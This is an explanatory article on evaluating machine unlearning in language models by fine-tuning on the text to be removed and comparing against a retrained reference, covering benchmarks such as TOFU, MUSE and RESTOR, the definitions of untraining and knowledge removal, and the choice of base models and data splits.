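# Testing Machine Unlearning in Language Models by First Fine-Tuning on the Text to Be Removed

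## What the design is and why it is used

Machine unlearning means removing chosen content from a trained machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. Training a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, adjusts billions of numbers called weights. The model does not keep its training texts as files, so deleting a document from the training data afterwards does not change the weights.

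Most of the demand for unlearning comes from deletion requests and copyright. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and similar laws elsewhere give people the right to have their personal data erased, and a model that can recite those data is hard to reconcile with that right. Authors and newspapers have sued AI companies for training on their texts. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) also mentions a €15 million fine that Italy's data-protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024 and that a court later overturned.

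To test whether an unlearning method works, researchers often first train an existing model a little further on the text to be removed, such as the Harry Potter books. They then apply the method and measure how much of the text is gone and what else the method damaged.

### Training in brief

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, which is long and expensive. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller collection chosen for a particular purpose.

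The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a text of n tokens it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

L(w) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; w)

where w stands for the weights. A token with a predicted probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. If a model can reproduce a text by heart, the loss on that text is close to zero.

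The gradient of the loss, ∇L, contains one number for each weight: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Training moves the weights the other way. One such update is a step,

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − λ∇L(wₜ)

and λ, the learning rate, sets its size. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into updates. The formula shows the plainest one; many unlearning experiments use AdamW, which also draws on the gradients of earlier steps and scales the update separately for each weight. Each step uses only a batch of the data, and an epoch is one pass through all of it. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning methods, worked with batches of 32 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 65,536 tokens a step. One epoch over their 2.4 million tokens of news articles therefore comes to about 37 steps.

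Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, changes the minus sign in the update to a plus, which makes the model worse at predicting the batch.

### The procedure

The full design needs three sets of texts and four models.

1. The researchers choose a **forget set**, the texts whose content they want to remove, and a **retain set**, the texts whose content the model should keep. They also put aside a **hold-out set** of texts like those in the forget set, which stays out of all training.
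2. They pick a **base model**, a pretrained model that ideally has never met any of these texts.
3. They fine-tune the base model on the forget set and the retain set together. This gives the **target model**, from which unlearning starts.
4. They return to the base model and fine-tune it with the same settings on the retain set alone. This gives the **retrained model**, which stands for perfect removal.
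5. They apply the unlearning method to the target model, which gives the **unlearned model**.

Papers use different names for these models. "Original model" can mean the base model in one paper and the target model in another, so it is worth checking which is meant before comparing numbers.

Comparing the base model with the target model shows whether the model learned the text during fine-tuning. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on the biographies of invented authors, scored answers about those authors from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the right answer. Fine-tuning raised the score of Meta's Llama 2 7B from 0.36 to 0.98 and that of Microsoft's smaller Phi-1.5 from 0.44 to 0.87. Both base models scored above a third even though they could not have known anything about the invented authors, presumably because of ordinary phrasing and words that the answer shares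 with the question.

For the same reason, the unlearned model should match the retrained model's scores rather than score zero. Lee and colleagues gave their models the openings of passages from the Harry Potter books and measured, on a scale of 100, how much each continuation overlapped with the real one. The target model scored 99.8 and the retrained model 14.3. On questions about the books, they scored 59.4 and 28.9. A perfect method would lower the unlearned model's scores to 14.3 and 28.9. It would also leave the model able to answer questions about the retain set, on which the retrained model scored 74.5.

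The hold-out set makes it possible to compare how well a single model predicts the forget set and text it was not trained on. The retrained model was trained on neither set, so it should predict both about equally well. If the unlearned model still predicts the forget set better, traces of the training remain (under-unlearning). If it predicts the forget set much worse than the hold-out set, the method has gone too far (over-unlearning), and an outsider could infer from the anomaly that the forget set was once in the training data.

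The design uses the retrained model as its standard, so it defines removal as making a model behave as if particular texts had been absent from its training. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) treats this as a different problem from removing everything a model knows about a subject.

### Why researchers put the content in themselves

Someone who wants to remove Harry Potter from a pretrained model has no list of the texts that taught the model about him. The pretraining data may have included the novels, and almost certainly included reviews, plot summaries, fan fiction and many passing mentions. Xu and colleagues point out that facts in a language model may come from unknown records, and that a forget set chosen for convenience can miss some of the texts that contributed. If some knowledge remains after unlearning, the experimenter cannot tell whether the method was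 weak or the forget set was incomplete. When a model is instead fine-tuned on text about invented authors, the fine-tuning data are the exact and only source of what it learns about them, as Maini and colleagues stress. The experimenter also controls how often the model is trained on each fact. Maini and colleagues wanted to imitate a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, since they expect deletion requests to concern such people more than presidents or pop stars.

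A pretrained model may also never have known the content, in which case a method that does nothing will appear to have removed it. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a paper on models that process images as well as text, gives this as the reason for fine-tuning first.

Fine-tuning also greatly reduces the computation needed to produce the retrained model. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that pretraining Llama 2 7B took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one graphics processor running for an hour. Pretraining a version without the Harry Potter books would take about as much again, and every new forget set would require another version. Lee and colleagues instead fine-tuned for five epochs, and each step took 4.14 seconds on eight A40 processors. For their news articles, this works out at about 183 steps for the target model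 and 122 for the retrained model, or some 21 minutes and just under three GPU-hours for both. The processors are not the same as Meta's, so the comparison is rough, but the argument does not depend on an exact ratio. Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two processors. They list the restriction to fine-tuned knowledge as a limitation of their benchmark "by design", accepted in exchange for control over exposure and a reference model that takes little computation to train.

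The alternative is to test unlearning on what a model already knows. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, call this "direct unlearning", in contrast to "fine-tuning-then-unlearning", and consider it closer to real deployment. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, collected 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. A good method lowers a model's score on these questions while its scores on general tests hold up. *RWKU* (2024) targets 200 famous people and has 13,131 probes for what a model knows about them, filtered to cover knowledge already present in common open models. These tests cover the knowledge that a company would actually have to remove. However, they have no retrained model for comparison, so they can show that a score fell but not how far it should have fallen. The fine-tune-first design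 has that reference, but its target may be too easy to remove. In the experiments of *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply within the first epoch of unlearning, while pretrained knowledge dropped much more slowly.

### Where the design came from

Direct unlearning of language models goes back at least to 2022, when Jang and colleagues used gradient ascent on text that pretrained models had memorised. Two papers from October 2023 tried to make models forget Harry Potter, one directly and the other after first fine-tuning the models on the text. Eldan and Russinovich, at Microsoft, tried to remove what Meta's released Llama 2 7B already knew of the books, which took about one GPU-hour. For *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) bought an e-book of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and two smaller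 open models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-2.7B, on it to be sure that the book was in their training data.

They then divided the book in two. One part was the forget set. They used the other part, which the models had also trained on, to test whether unlearning affected passages outside the forget set. For each test, they prompted the model with 200 characters from the book and compared the next 200 characters it generated with the real text using BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences. A completion that scored above a fixed threshold counted as a leak. They drew 100 prompts from each part of the book and another 100 from BookCorpus, a collection of other books, to test the models on ordinary text.

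The comparison covered three kinds of model. The "original" model is the target model, already fine-tuned on the novel. The "finetuning" baseline is the target model trained further on BookCorpus, to see whether training on other books would remove what it had learned from the novel. The unlearned models were trained by gradient ascent, with or without an extra term ("mismatch") that trained the model to answer prompts from the book with unrelated text. Both versions also kept the model's predictions on BookCorpus close to those of the target model. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the leak rate on the forget set and the second is the rate on the rest of the book.

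| Base model | Target model | Trained further on BookCorpus | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 15% / 20% | 78% / 76% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| OPT-2.7B | 74% / 70% | 80% / 71% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 81% / 81% | 81% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 1% |

Leaks almost disappeared, even for passages outside the forget set, and the quality of completions on BookCorpus barely changed. For Llama 2, the average score from an automatic quality rater was −4.66 both before and after plain gradient ascent. But when prompted with a passage from the book, the unlearned models mostly repeated a single character, unlike models that had never been trained on it. The share of distinct tokens in Llama 2's output fell from 0.67 to 0.007. Yao and colleagues expected this because their method used examples only of what not to write, and they considered nonsense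 an acceptable result.

The OPT-1.3B result is odd because the model's leak rate rose from 15% to 78% after training on books other than Harry Potter. Yao and colleagues explain that the small target model wrote short sentences unrelated to the novel, and that training on BookCorpus led it to write longer ones that were related to Harry Potter but "pure hallucinations". If so, some invented text was counted as leaked, and the high rates elsewhere in the table may not all reflect copying either. The baseline for Llama 2 is also weaker than it looks. It ran for twice as many batches as gradient ascent, but at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁶ rather than 2×10⁻⁴, so it had little chance to change the model. For OPT-2.7B the two learning rates were equal, so the contrast between 80% and 0% is fair.

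A more basic gap is that the table has no results for a model that was not fine-tuned on the book. Yao and colleagues ruled out retraining as too expensive and used the target model as their standard for ordinary text. Because they had fine-tuned only on the novel, they could have used the base models they already had as the reference. This matters a good deal for Llama 2 because Eldan and Russinovich found that it could already recall the books in detail. Without a figure for the base model, nobody can say how much of the 81% came from the fine-tuning.

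Two benchmarks from 2024, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Lee and colleagues, closed that gap and made the injected design standard. Both compared every method with a model retrained without the forget set, and both took care to use a forget set that the base model had not seen. Maini and colleagues invented theirs, while Lee and colleagues checked release dates and pretraining data. By the end of 2025, *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* described fine-tuning first and unlearning afterwards as the procedure of most benchmarks in the field.

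## Deciding what counts as removed

Before fine-tuning, an evaluator has to decide what the unlearned model should be like. That decision determines which texts to leave out when training the reference model and which scores count as success. Researchers use "unlearning" for at least three goals. Untraining removes the influence of particular texts. Knowledge removal removes everything the model knows about a subject. Restoration brings back the answers the model gave before misleading texts changed them.

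### Untraining

The formal definition of untraining grew out of research on privacy. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* adopts a version from 2021 by Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, and D∖S the data without the forget set. A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the target model and A(D∖S) the retrained model. U is the unlearning method, which receives the target model, S and D. The method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for any D and S and for every set R of possible models,

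Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

Pr means probability and ∈ means "belongs to". The definition uses probabilities because training is partly random; for example, a different order of batches gives slightly different weights. R can be any collection of models, such as all those that answer a certain question correctly. The small numbers ε and δ set how far the two procedures may differ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so if 20% of retraining runs would produce a model that answers the question correctly, between 18.1% and 22.1% of unlearning runs must also produce one. The second inequality limits what the unlearned model may retain, and the first limits how much more it may lose than the retrained model did.

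Checking this definition properly would take many retrained models, but most experiments have only one. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured how much retrained models differ from each other. They taught small language models invented facts and repeated the retraining with different random draws. In the median model family, the loss on one in ten removed facts shifted by at least 0.93 between draws, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. In the noisiest family, the loss on one in ten shifted by at least 2.92. An unlearned model whose loss differs from the reference model's by less than this may be as good as a second retrained model.

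How much untraining changes a model depends on how much the forget set mattered in the first place. Self-influence, which Feldman introduced in 2020 as a memorisation score, measures this for a single training example i with input xᵢ and correct output yᵢ:

mem(A, D, i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, f ∼ A(D)] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, f ∼ A(D∖{xᵢ})]

Here f ∼ A(D) means that f is a model produced by training on D, and D∖{xᵢ} is the same data without example i. If someone has labelled a photograph of a cat "chair", only a model trained on that photograph will call it a chair, so the score is high. For an ordinary, correctly labelled cat it is close to zero, because the other cats in the data teach the same thing. Cross-influence measures the effect of example i on the answer to a different example j:

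xinf(A, D, i, j) = Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ, f ∼ A(D)] − Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ, f ∼ A(D∖{xᵢ})]

If a forget set has little self-influence or cross-influence, perfect untraining leaves the model unchanged. If it has high self-influence and low cross-influence, the model loses only the forgotten examples. If both are high, the model also gets worse at other things, as it should. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model trained without permission on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. If those solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, untraining has to remove that improvement, even though a company would rather keep it.

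The scores need care with books because each one measures the influence of a single example. If ten chapters mention the same fact, removing one may have almost no effect on whether the model knows it, because the other nine remain. Removing all ten can still remove the fact, so an experiment needs to consider the influence of the whole forget set.

A model may therefore still answer questions about a text after successful untraining, if the remaining data contain the answers or make them easy to guess. This happens even with invented facts. In Yang and Yeung's test on the invented authors in *TOFU*, the retrained model had a loss of roughly 0.5 to 2 on answers it had never seen, against about 8 on new questions made up for comparison.

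### Knowledge removal

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* offers what it calls a sketch of a definition for knowledge removal. Let S^full be all the examples in D that express a concept or behaviour, and let the forget set S be a representative part of them. The unlearned model U(A(D), S, D) should be statistically indistinguishable from A(D∖S^full), a model trained on none of S^full. The method receives only S, so it must generalise from those examples to the rest of S^full. When S contains every relevant example, the two goals are the same.

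Methods built for untraining can fail badly at this. The paper cites experiments by Goel and colleagues (2024) in which such methods handled corrupted training data when the forget set contained all of the corrupted data, but failed when the set contained only part of it.

S^full is hard to list for a model trained on web text. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) searched one training collection for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". Five-word sequences found in the collection covered 94.2% of the song, and the matches came from at least 147 documents. Copies and quotations of the song appeared in program code, a restaurant review and a programming forum. Some capabilities may have no S^full at all. For example, a model could learn to detect edges in images from almost any picture. In the fine-tune-first design, the experimenter can list S^full as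 long as the base model knew nothing about the subject.

### One novel under both goals

Suppose researchers take a base model that knows nothing about Harry Potter and fine-tune it on one of the novels and a fan encyclopedia of that novel. They want the model to forget only the novel. The encyclopedia mentions that Harry sleeps in the cupboard under the stairs, but not that Aunt Petunia tells her son there is more in the frying pan.

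The reference for untraining is the base model fine-tuned on the encyclopedia alone. The reference for knowledge removal is the base model itself, because S^full then also includes the encyclopedia.

| Request | After untraining | After knowledge removal |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a page of the novel word for word | Fails, unless the encyclopedia quotes the page | Fails |
| Where does Harry sleep? (in both texts) | Answers | Can only guess |
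| What does Aunt Petunia tell her son? (novel only) | Can only guess | Can only guess |
| A question that only the encyclopedia covers | Answers | Can only guess |
| What is the capital of France? | Answers | Answers |

An evaluator testing for untraining would count correct answers from the encyclopedia as utility, while one testing for knowledge removal would count them as leaks. Jha and colleagues have a narrower aim than either. They want to stop a model from reproducing songs and books but still have it answer factual questions about them, including the one about the cupboard, so only the first row of the table should change.

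Lee and colleagues built a real version of this case, with the Harry Potter books as the forget set and articles from a fan wiki as the retain set. They judge utility by questions about the wiki, which fits untraining. But they also ask that the model be "incapable of responding to questions about the forget set", and their own retrained model scored 28.9 on those questions, so it does not meet that standard. Plain gradient ascent scored zero, which Lee and colleagues count as a success on that criterion. For untraining, zero is too low because it is well below the retrained model's score.

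*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine unlearning methods could remove facts found only in the forgotten text while keeping facts that also appear elsewhere. It used five documents, written in different styles, about 120 invented professors. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 of its own. One document was the forget set. On a 100-point scale for overlap with the right answer, the target model scored 98.6 on the shared professors and 83.8 on those found only in the forget set, while the retrained model scored 98.3 and 5.2. None of the unlearning methods came close to the retrained model. They scored between 33.5 and 74.0 on the shared facts, which should have survived, and between 24.3 and 55.1 on the facts that should have disappeared. Part of the damage comes from the stopping rule, which let each method run until its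 score on facts found only in the retain set fell below 70. Even so, eight of the nine methods damaged the shared facts more than those retain-only facts, relative to the retrained model.

The goal also determines which other tests make sense. Membership inference, which tries to detect whether a text was in the training data, suits untraining. It is a weak test of knowledge removal, because a model can treat the forget set like unseen text and still know the subject from other sources. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* discusses a finding that models stop producing the exact text after gradient ascent but still express its content in other words. This is a failure of knowledge removal, but it counts as a failure of untraining only if the retrained model would not do the same.

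### Restoring what the model believed before

In the novel example, the base model had no correct answer for fine-tuning to overwrite. If it had already answered that Harry sleeps in the cupboard, and the researchers had then fine-tuned it on a parody in which he sleeps in the attic, a good unlearning method should restore the original answer. This is still a form of untraining, because the reference is a model that never trained on the parody. But this reference gives the right answer, so a refusal or a new mistake no longer counts as success.

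In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,051 facts about 50 people. Llama 3 8B got 65.84% of them right. They replaced facts with plausible false ones and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages, each with five false facts about one person, so that each false fact appeared about 60 times. Some versions of the passages also contained 5 to 25 unrelated true facts. They fine-tuned the model on these passages for five epochs, then applied three unlearning methods without supplying any of the correct answers.

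Besides gradient ascent, the researchers tried two other methods. One (KL) pushes the model's predictions on the passages away from the target model's. The other, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats the passages as examples of bad output. All three methods also trained on general web text to keep the model fluent. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-3.5 judged correct. The researchers checked 100 of its judgements by hand and found that 94 were right.

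| Unrelated true facts per passage | Target model | Gradient ascent | KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.46 | 49.32 | 62.10 | 63.12 |
| 5 | 50.71 | 42.17 | 45.16 | 64.92 |
| 10 | 49.35 | 32.73 | 41.80 | 62.80 |
| 15 | 50.36 | 34.85 | 47.52 | 63.95 |
| 20 | 45.72 | 35.29 | 41.95 | 63.41 |
| 25 | 44.45 | 38.03 | 44.65 | 63.91 |

NPO brought the model almost back to where it had started. NPO had no access to the correct facts, so they must still have been in the weights. Gradient ascent made the model worse than the false passages had.

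For the version with 20 unrelated facts, Rezaei and colleagues then looked at the questions that the base model had answered correctly but the target model had not. NPO restored the right answer to 73% of these questions, KL to 39% and gradient ascent to 21%. For most of the rest, the model gave a new wrong answer. On a test that checked only whether the false answer was gone, the three methods would have scored nearly the same, at 94%, 89% and 88%.

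The ranking is less stable than it appears from these numbers. With passages generated from different prompts, gradient ascent and KL did recover part of the lost knowledge. In one version, the target model scored 39.8%, and the two methods raised this to 53.3% and 57.0%. In another test, the researchers corrupted the model more broadly by putting the names of five of the people into unrelated Wikipedia passages. Accuracy on those five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method raised it above 32.4%.

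NPO also did much worse in a later test with Llama 3.1 8B and different code. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) reports that it raised accuracy only from 44.3% to 48.5%, while the reference model had 64.8%. The paper's own method fine-tunes an earlier saved version of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the target model. It reached 64.0%, but the saved version here was the reference model itself, so using that model unchanged would have scored better. The tests on OLMo 2 7B are more convincing, because the method recovered most of the lost accuracy even from a version saved trillions of training tokens earlier (45.7%, against 37.6% for the target model and 49.8% for the reference).

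Going back to the base model works as a shortcut in *RESTOR* because the fine-tuning data contains nothing the model should keep. Yang and Yeung removed the shortcut by teaching their models a second set of invented facts to retain. Going back to the base model then erases those facts too, raising the loss on them to 6.6, compared with 2.4 for the retrained model.

### Disagreements about the names

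*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* reserves "unlearning" for removing knowledge. Yoon and colleagues instead want "machine unlearning" to mean only removing a specified set of training data, with names such as suppression, editing or alignment for everything else. They would accept qualified terms like "data unlearning" if each came with a fixed reference model and matching tests.

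Researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning", but *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* argues that these terms leave open whether they describe the procedure or its result. Applying a method to a set of documents may change nothing, remove only the documents' influence, or remove a whole concept, and it is unclear which of these results should be called "data unlearning". This criticism is only partly fair, because *Revisiting the Past* uses the older terms and still defines data-level unlearning precisely enough, by reference to a model trained without the data. Its definition of concept-level unlearning, as stopping a model from generating content about a topic, does lack a reference model.

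Another objection is that common terms are unnecessary if every paper states its own setting. The paper concedes that getting a large field to agree would be hard, but expects shared definitions to make it easier to compare results and choose suitable methods and metrics. Some evidence supports this. Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers used *TOFU* without its retrained model and judged success by whether the answers had disappeared, which changes the benchmark's goal but keeps its name. Papers also disagree about what earlier work set out to do. Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter experiment is classed as untraining in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, as concept-level unlearning in *Revisiting the Past*, and as knowledge editing in Yoon and colleagues' paper.

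## Choosing the texts and the starting model

Researchers have to choose the texts and the base model together, because the test only works if the base model has not already learned the content. Most published experiments use real books, recent news or invented people.

### Novels, news and invented authors

MUSE, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, has two separate corpora, Books and News. In Books, the forget set consists of Harry Potter novels and the retain set of articles from a fan wiki. Novels suit tests of verbatim memorisation because they are long, continuous and under copyright. To test knowledge as well, Lee and colleagues cut the texts into excerpts of 2,048 tokens and, for each one, had GPT-4 write questions answerable only from that excerpt, with short answers copied from it word for word. They discarded any pair whose answer did not appear in the excerpt, but some bad questions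 remained. In one example from the paper, the question is which spell opens things, and the listed answer is "Portuguese" because the wiki passage contains the phrase "Portuguese for 'open'", so a model that correctly answered "Alohomora" would get no credit.

News consists of BBC articles. One of them reports that the MP Stuart McDonald has become treasurer of the Scottish National Party, and the matching question is what position he was appointed to. Lee and colleagues divided the articles at random, so the forget, retain and hold-out sets share a style and cover the same kinds of events. News is also plentiful, so they could enlarge the forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens to test bigger requests, and then split it into four parts to simulate successive requests.

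For TOFU, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. A first trial with a simple prompt produced 50 authors who were mostly born between 1970 and 1980, often in August, and whose book titles often contained "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". A model could guess details like these without having learned them. For the final version, they fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the book titles from a list of real books. A typical question is what genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, or 1%, 5% or 10% of the data.

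The texts about the invented authors are short, and some contain hardly anything to forget. For example, one question is about what Raven Marais will do next. The reference answer is that Marais "continues to experiment", often keeps specific plans secret, and is interested in film from other cultures. A model that was never trained on text about Marais might write something similar.

| | MUSE Books | MUSE News | TOFU |
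|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | Harry Potter novels, 1.1M tokens | BBC articles, 0.8M (enlarged version 3.3M) | 2, 10 or 20 authors, roughly 1,500, 7,500 or 15,000 tokens |
| Retain set | Fan wiki, 0.5M | BBC articles, 1.6M | The other authors |
| Extra retain texts for the unlearning methods | Fan wiki, 0.2M | BBC articles, 1.6M | None |
| Hold-out set | Harry Potter novels, 0.6M | BBC articles, 2.0M | None |
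| Base model | ICLM-7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, Phi-1.5 |

The TOFU sizes are estimates based on a total of 0.15 million tokens reported by Lee and colleagues. They list this as the size of the forget set, but it must be the size of the whole dataset. It works out to about 38 tokens per pair across all 4,000 pairs, whereas the 400 pairs in the largest forget set would have to be implausibly long, at 375 tokens each.

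Published descriptions of Books also conflict. One table in Lee and colleagues' paper lists its forget set at 3.3 million tokens, and three others list it at 1.1 million. The larger figure is almost certainly the size of the enlarged News set, entered in the wrong place, so 1.1 million is the one to use. The paper's statement that MUSE is 22 times larger than TOFU depends on the 3.3 million figure. At 1.1 million tokens, the Books forget set is about seven times the size of TOFU.

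In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei and colleagues describe Books as 29 books, four of which the model should forget while it keeps the others. But in Lee and colleagues' own account, the retained texts are wiki articles, and the only novels outside the forget set are in the hold-out set. The forget set may well contain four novels, and the total of 29 would make sense if it counted files of wiki text as books. The difference affects how to read the results, because keeping wiki articles is a different test from keeping 25 other novels.

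### A base model that has not read the text

Lee and colleagues required a base model that had not been trained on any of their three sets. For News they used Llama 2 7B, which they describe as older than the articles. For Books they used ICLM-7B, a research model whose pretraining data did not include the novels.

Few well-known models would have qualified as the starting model for Books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, and repeated this about every ten characters until the end of the book. The table shows the share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that falls within 50-token continuations with at least the stated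 probability.

| Model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Given only the first few words of the novel, Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of the whole book. The researchers' program only had to supply the next chapter heading when the model would otherwise have stopped at the end of a chapter. Fine-tuning a base model like this on the novel would add little. The retrained model could also reproduce the book, so its score would be close to the target model's, leaving almost no difference to use in measuring unlearning.

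The risk depends on the book as well as the model. Most of the 200 books left little trace in most models. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, was below 0.4% in every model. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, covered about 4% and 6%. Smaller models generally memorise less, so the risk is lower in most unlearning experiments, which use models of 7 or 8 billion weights. But newer Llama models typically memorise more of a given book than older ones of the same size, so a book may become unsafe to use when the experiment moves to a newer Llama model.

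A low score does not show that a model was never trained on the book. Pythia 12B was trained on Books3, a collection of pirated books that includes this novel, yet it could reproduce less than 1% of the text. It may have learned the plot without being able to reproduce the text. ICLM-7B may have done the same from web pages about the books.

Benchmarks also become contaminated when researchers use them with newer models. Rezaei and colleagues ran Books on OLMo 2 7B and on newer Llama models. According to Cooper and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on Books3. A Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned only on the retain set has therefore been trained on at least one of the novels, which makes it a poor stand-in for a model that has not. TOFU's fictional authors were in no model's training data when Maini and colleagues published them in January 2024, but the dataset has been on the public web since then,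 and later models may have trained on it. Anyone using a newer base model can avoid this by generating new fictional authors with the published prompt.

News articles become unsuitable over time in the same way, so their dates need checking. Lee and colleagues collected their articles after August 2023, but some of the events are older. One sample question is about who will moderate Ron DeSantis's Twitter Spaces event, which took place in May 2023, two months before Meta released Llama 2. Llama 2 is still a suitable choice because its pretraining data ends in September 2022. The date to compare is therefore the end of the pretraining data, not the model's release. New articles can also repeat old facts. Another sample is about a father whose son was killed by an IRA bomb 30 years earlier.

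In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) select topics by the date of the event rather than the date of the article. They extract single facts from Wikipedia pages on topics whose defining event came after the release of their base model, Llama 3.1, such as Hurricane Helene in 2024. This removes most old news, although a page about a new event can still contain background that the model learned in training.

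### Checking the base model before training

Release dates and lists of training data are indirect evidence, and many developers do not publish such lists. The method of Cooper and colleagues tests the model directly and needs no text generation. For a passage of 100 tokens, the probability that the model continues the first half with the exact second half is

p = ∏ₜ₌₅₁¹⁰⁰ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; w)

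Running the passage through the model once gives all 50 factors. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorised if p is at least 0.1%. To reach that threshold, the model must give the right token a probability of about 87% on average across the 50 tokens, which corresponds to an average loss of about 0.14 per token.

They tested this threshold on text the models could not have memorised. In a novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ends, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations reached even 10⁻¹³ per cent. They also tried an older book on Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. The only passages above the threshold were quotations that probably appeared elsewhere in its training data, including one from the King James Bible and one from a Barack Obama speech.

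A check before fine-tuning could follow these steps:

1. Run the extraction test on the forget set and the hold-out set, ignoring copyright notices and famous quotations. Repeat it with longer openings. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of the book with openings of 50 tokens and nearly 80% with openings of 800.
2. Run the same test on a comparable text written after the end of the base model's training data. If the forget set scores clearly higher, choose another text or another model.
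3. Ask the base model the questions that will later measure knowledge of the forget set. The score will not be zero, since Llama 2 scored 0.36 on authors who do not exist, so it needs a comparison with questions of the same form about invented people or events.
4. Compare the average loss on the forget set and the hold-out set. A clear gap means either that the model already knows one of them or that the two sets differ in difficulty. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence, because the model may know both.

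The extraction test is worth repeating on the retrained model. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, report that fine-tuning can activate verbatim recall of copyrighted books. A base model could therefore pass the test, then recite the forget set after fine-tuning on the retain set alone. For the same reason, a chatbot's refusal to recite a book is no evidence that the book is absent from its weights.

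### Drawing the three sets

The split between the forget and retain sets should follow the request that the experiment imitates. Maini and colleagues want a model to forget everything about a person, so they keep all 20 questions about each author in the same set. If they had divided the questions at random, the retain set would have contained facts about people the model was supposed to forget.

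Newspapers return to the same story for days, so a random split of articles can put one report of an event in the forget set and another in the retain set. This overlap may explain part of the retrained model's score of 33.1 on questions about the News articles in the forget set. Grouping the articles by event before splitting them would prevent most of the overlap.

In Books, the forget set and the retain set share a subject but differ in style. This is realistic, since a company asked to remove the novels would want to keep what encyclopedias say about them. But a method might pass the test by damaging the model's ability to write narrative prose, and questions about the wiki would not reveal that damage. It is also hard to tell whether a method has separated the two sets by content or by style. A second retain set of other novels would help with both problems, if the base model does not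 know those novels either.

Shao and colleagues match the facts to be forgotten more closely with the facts to be kept. They pair each topic to be forgotten with a similar one to be kept, such as Hurricane Helene with Hurricane Milton, and then pair individual facts that have the same type of question and answer. This gives 800 pairs, with questions in English and nine other languages. If a method damages the model's knowledge of Milton while removing Helene, the damage shows up in the matched questions but might not in a general knowledge test. Shao and colleagues also cite Chang and others, who found that performance is especially likely to drop on questions with a sentence structure similar to the forgotten ones.

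The hold-out set should resemble the forget set as closely as possible, because any difference between them biases the privacy scores even when unlearning is perfect. A random split achieves this for News. For Books, Lee and colleagues held out other Harry Potter text, which matches in style but is not independent, because a model trained on some of the novels learns names and places that make the others easier to predict. Shao and colleagues took their hold-out facts from those left unmatched during matching. These may be unusual kinds of fact, and so less comparable with the forget set than the retained facts are.

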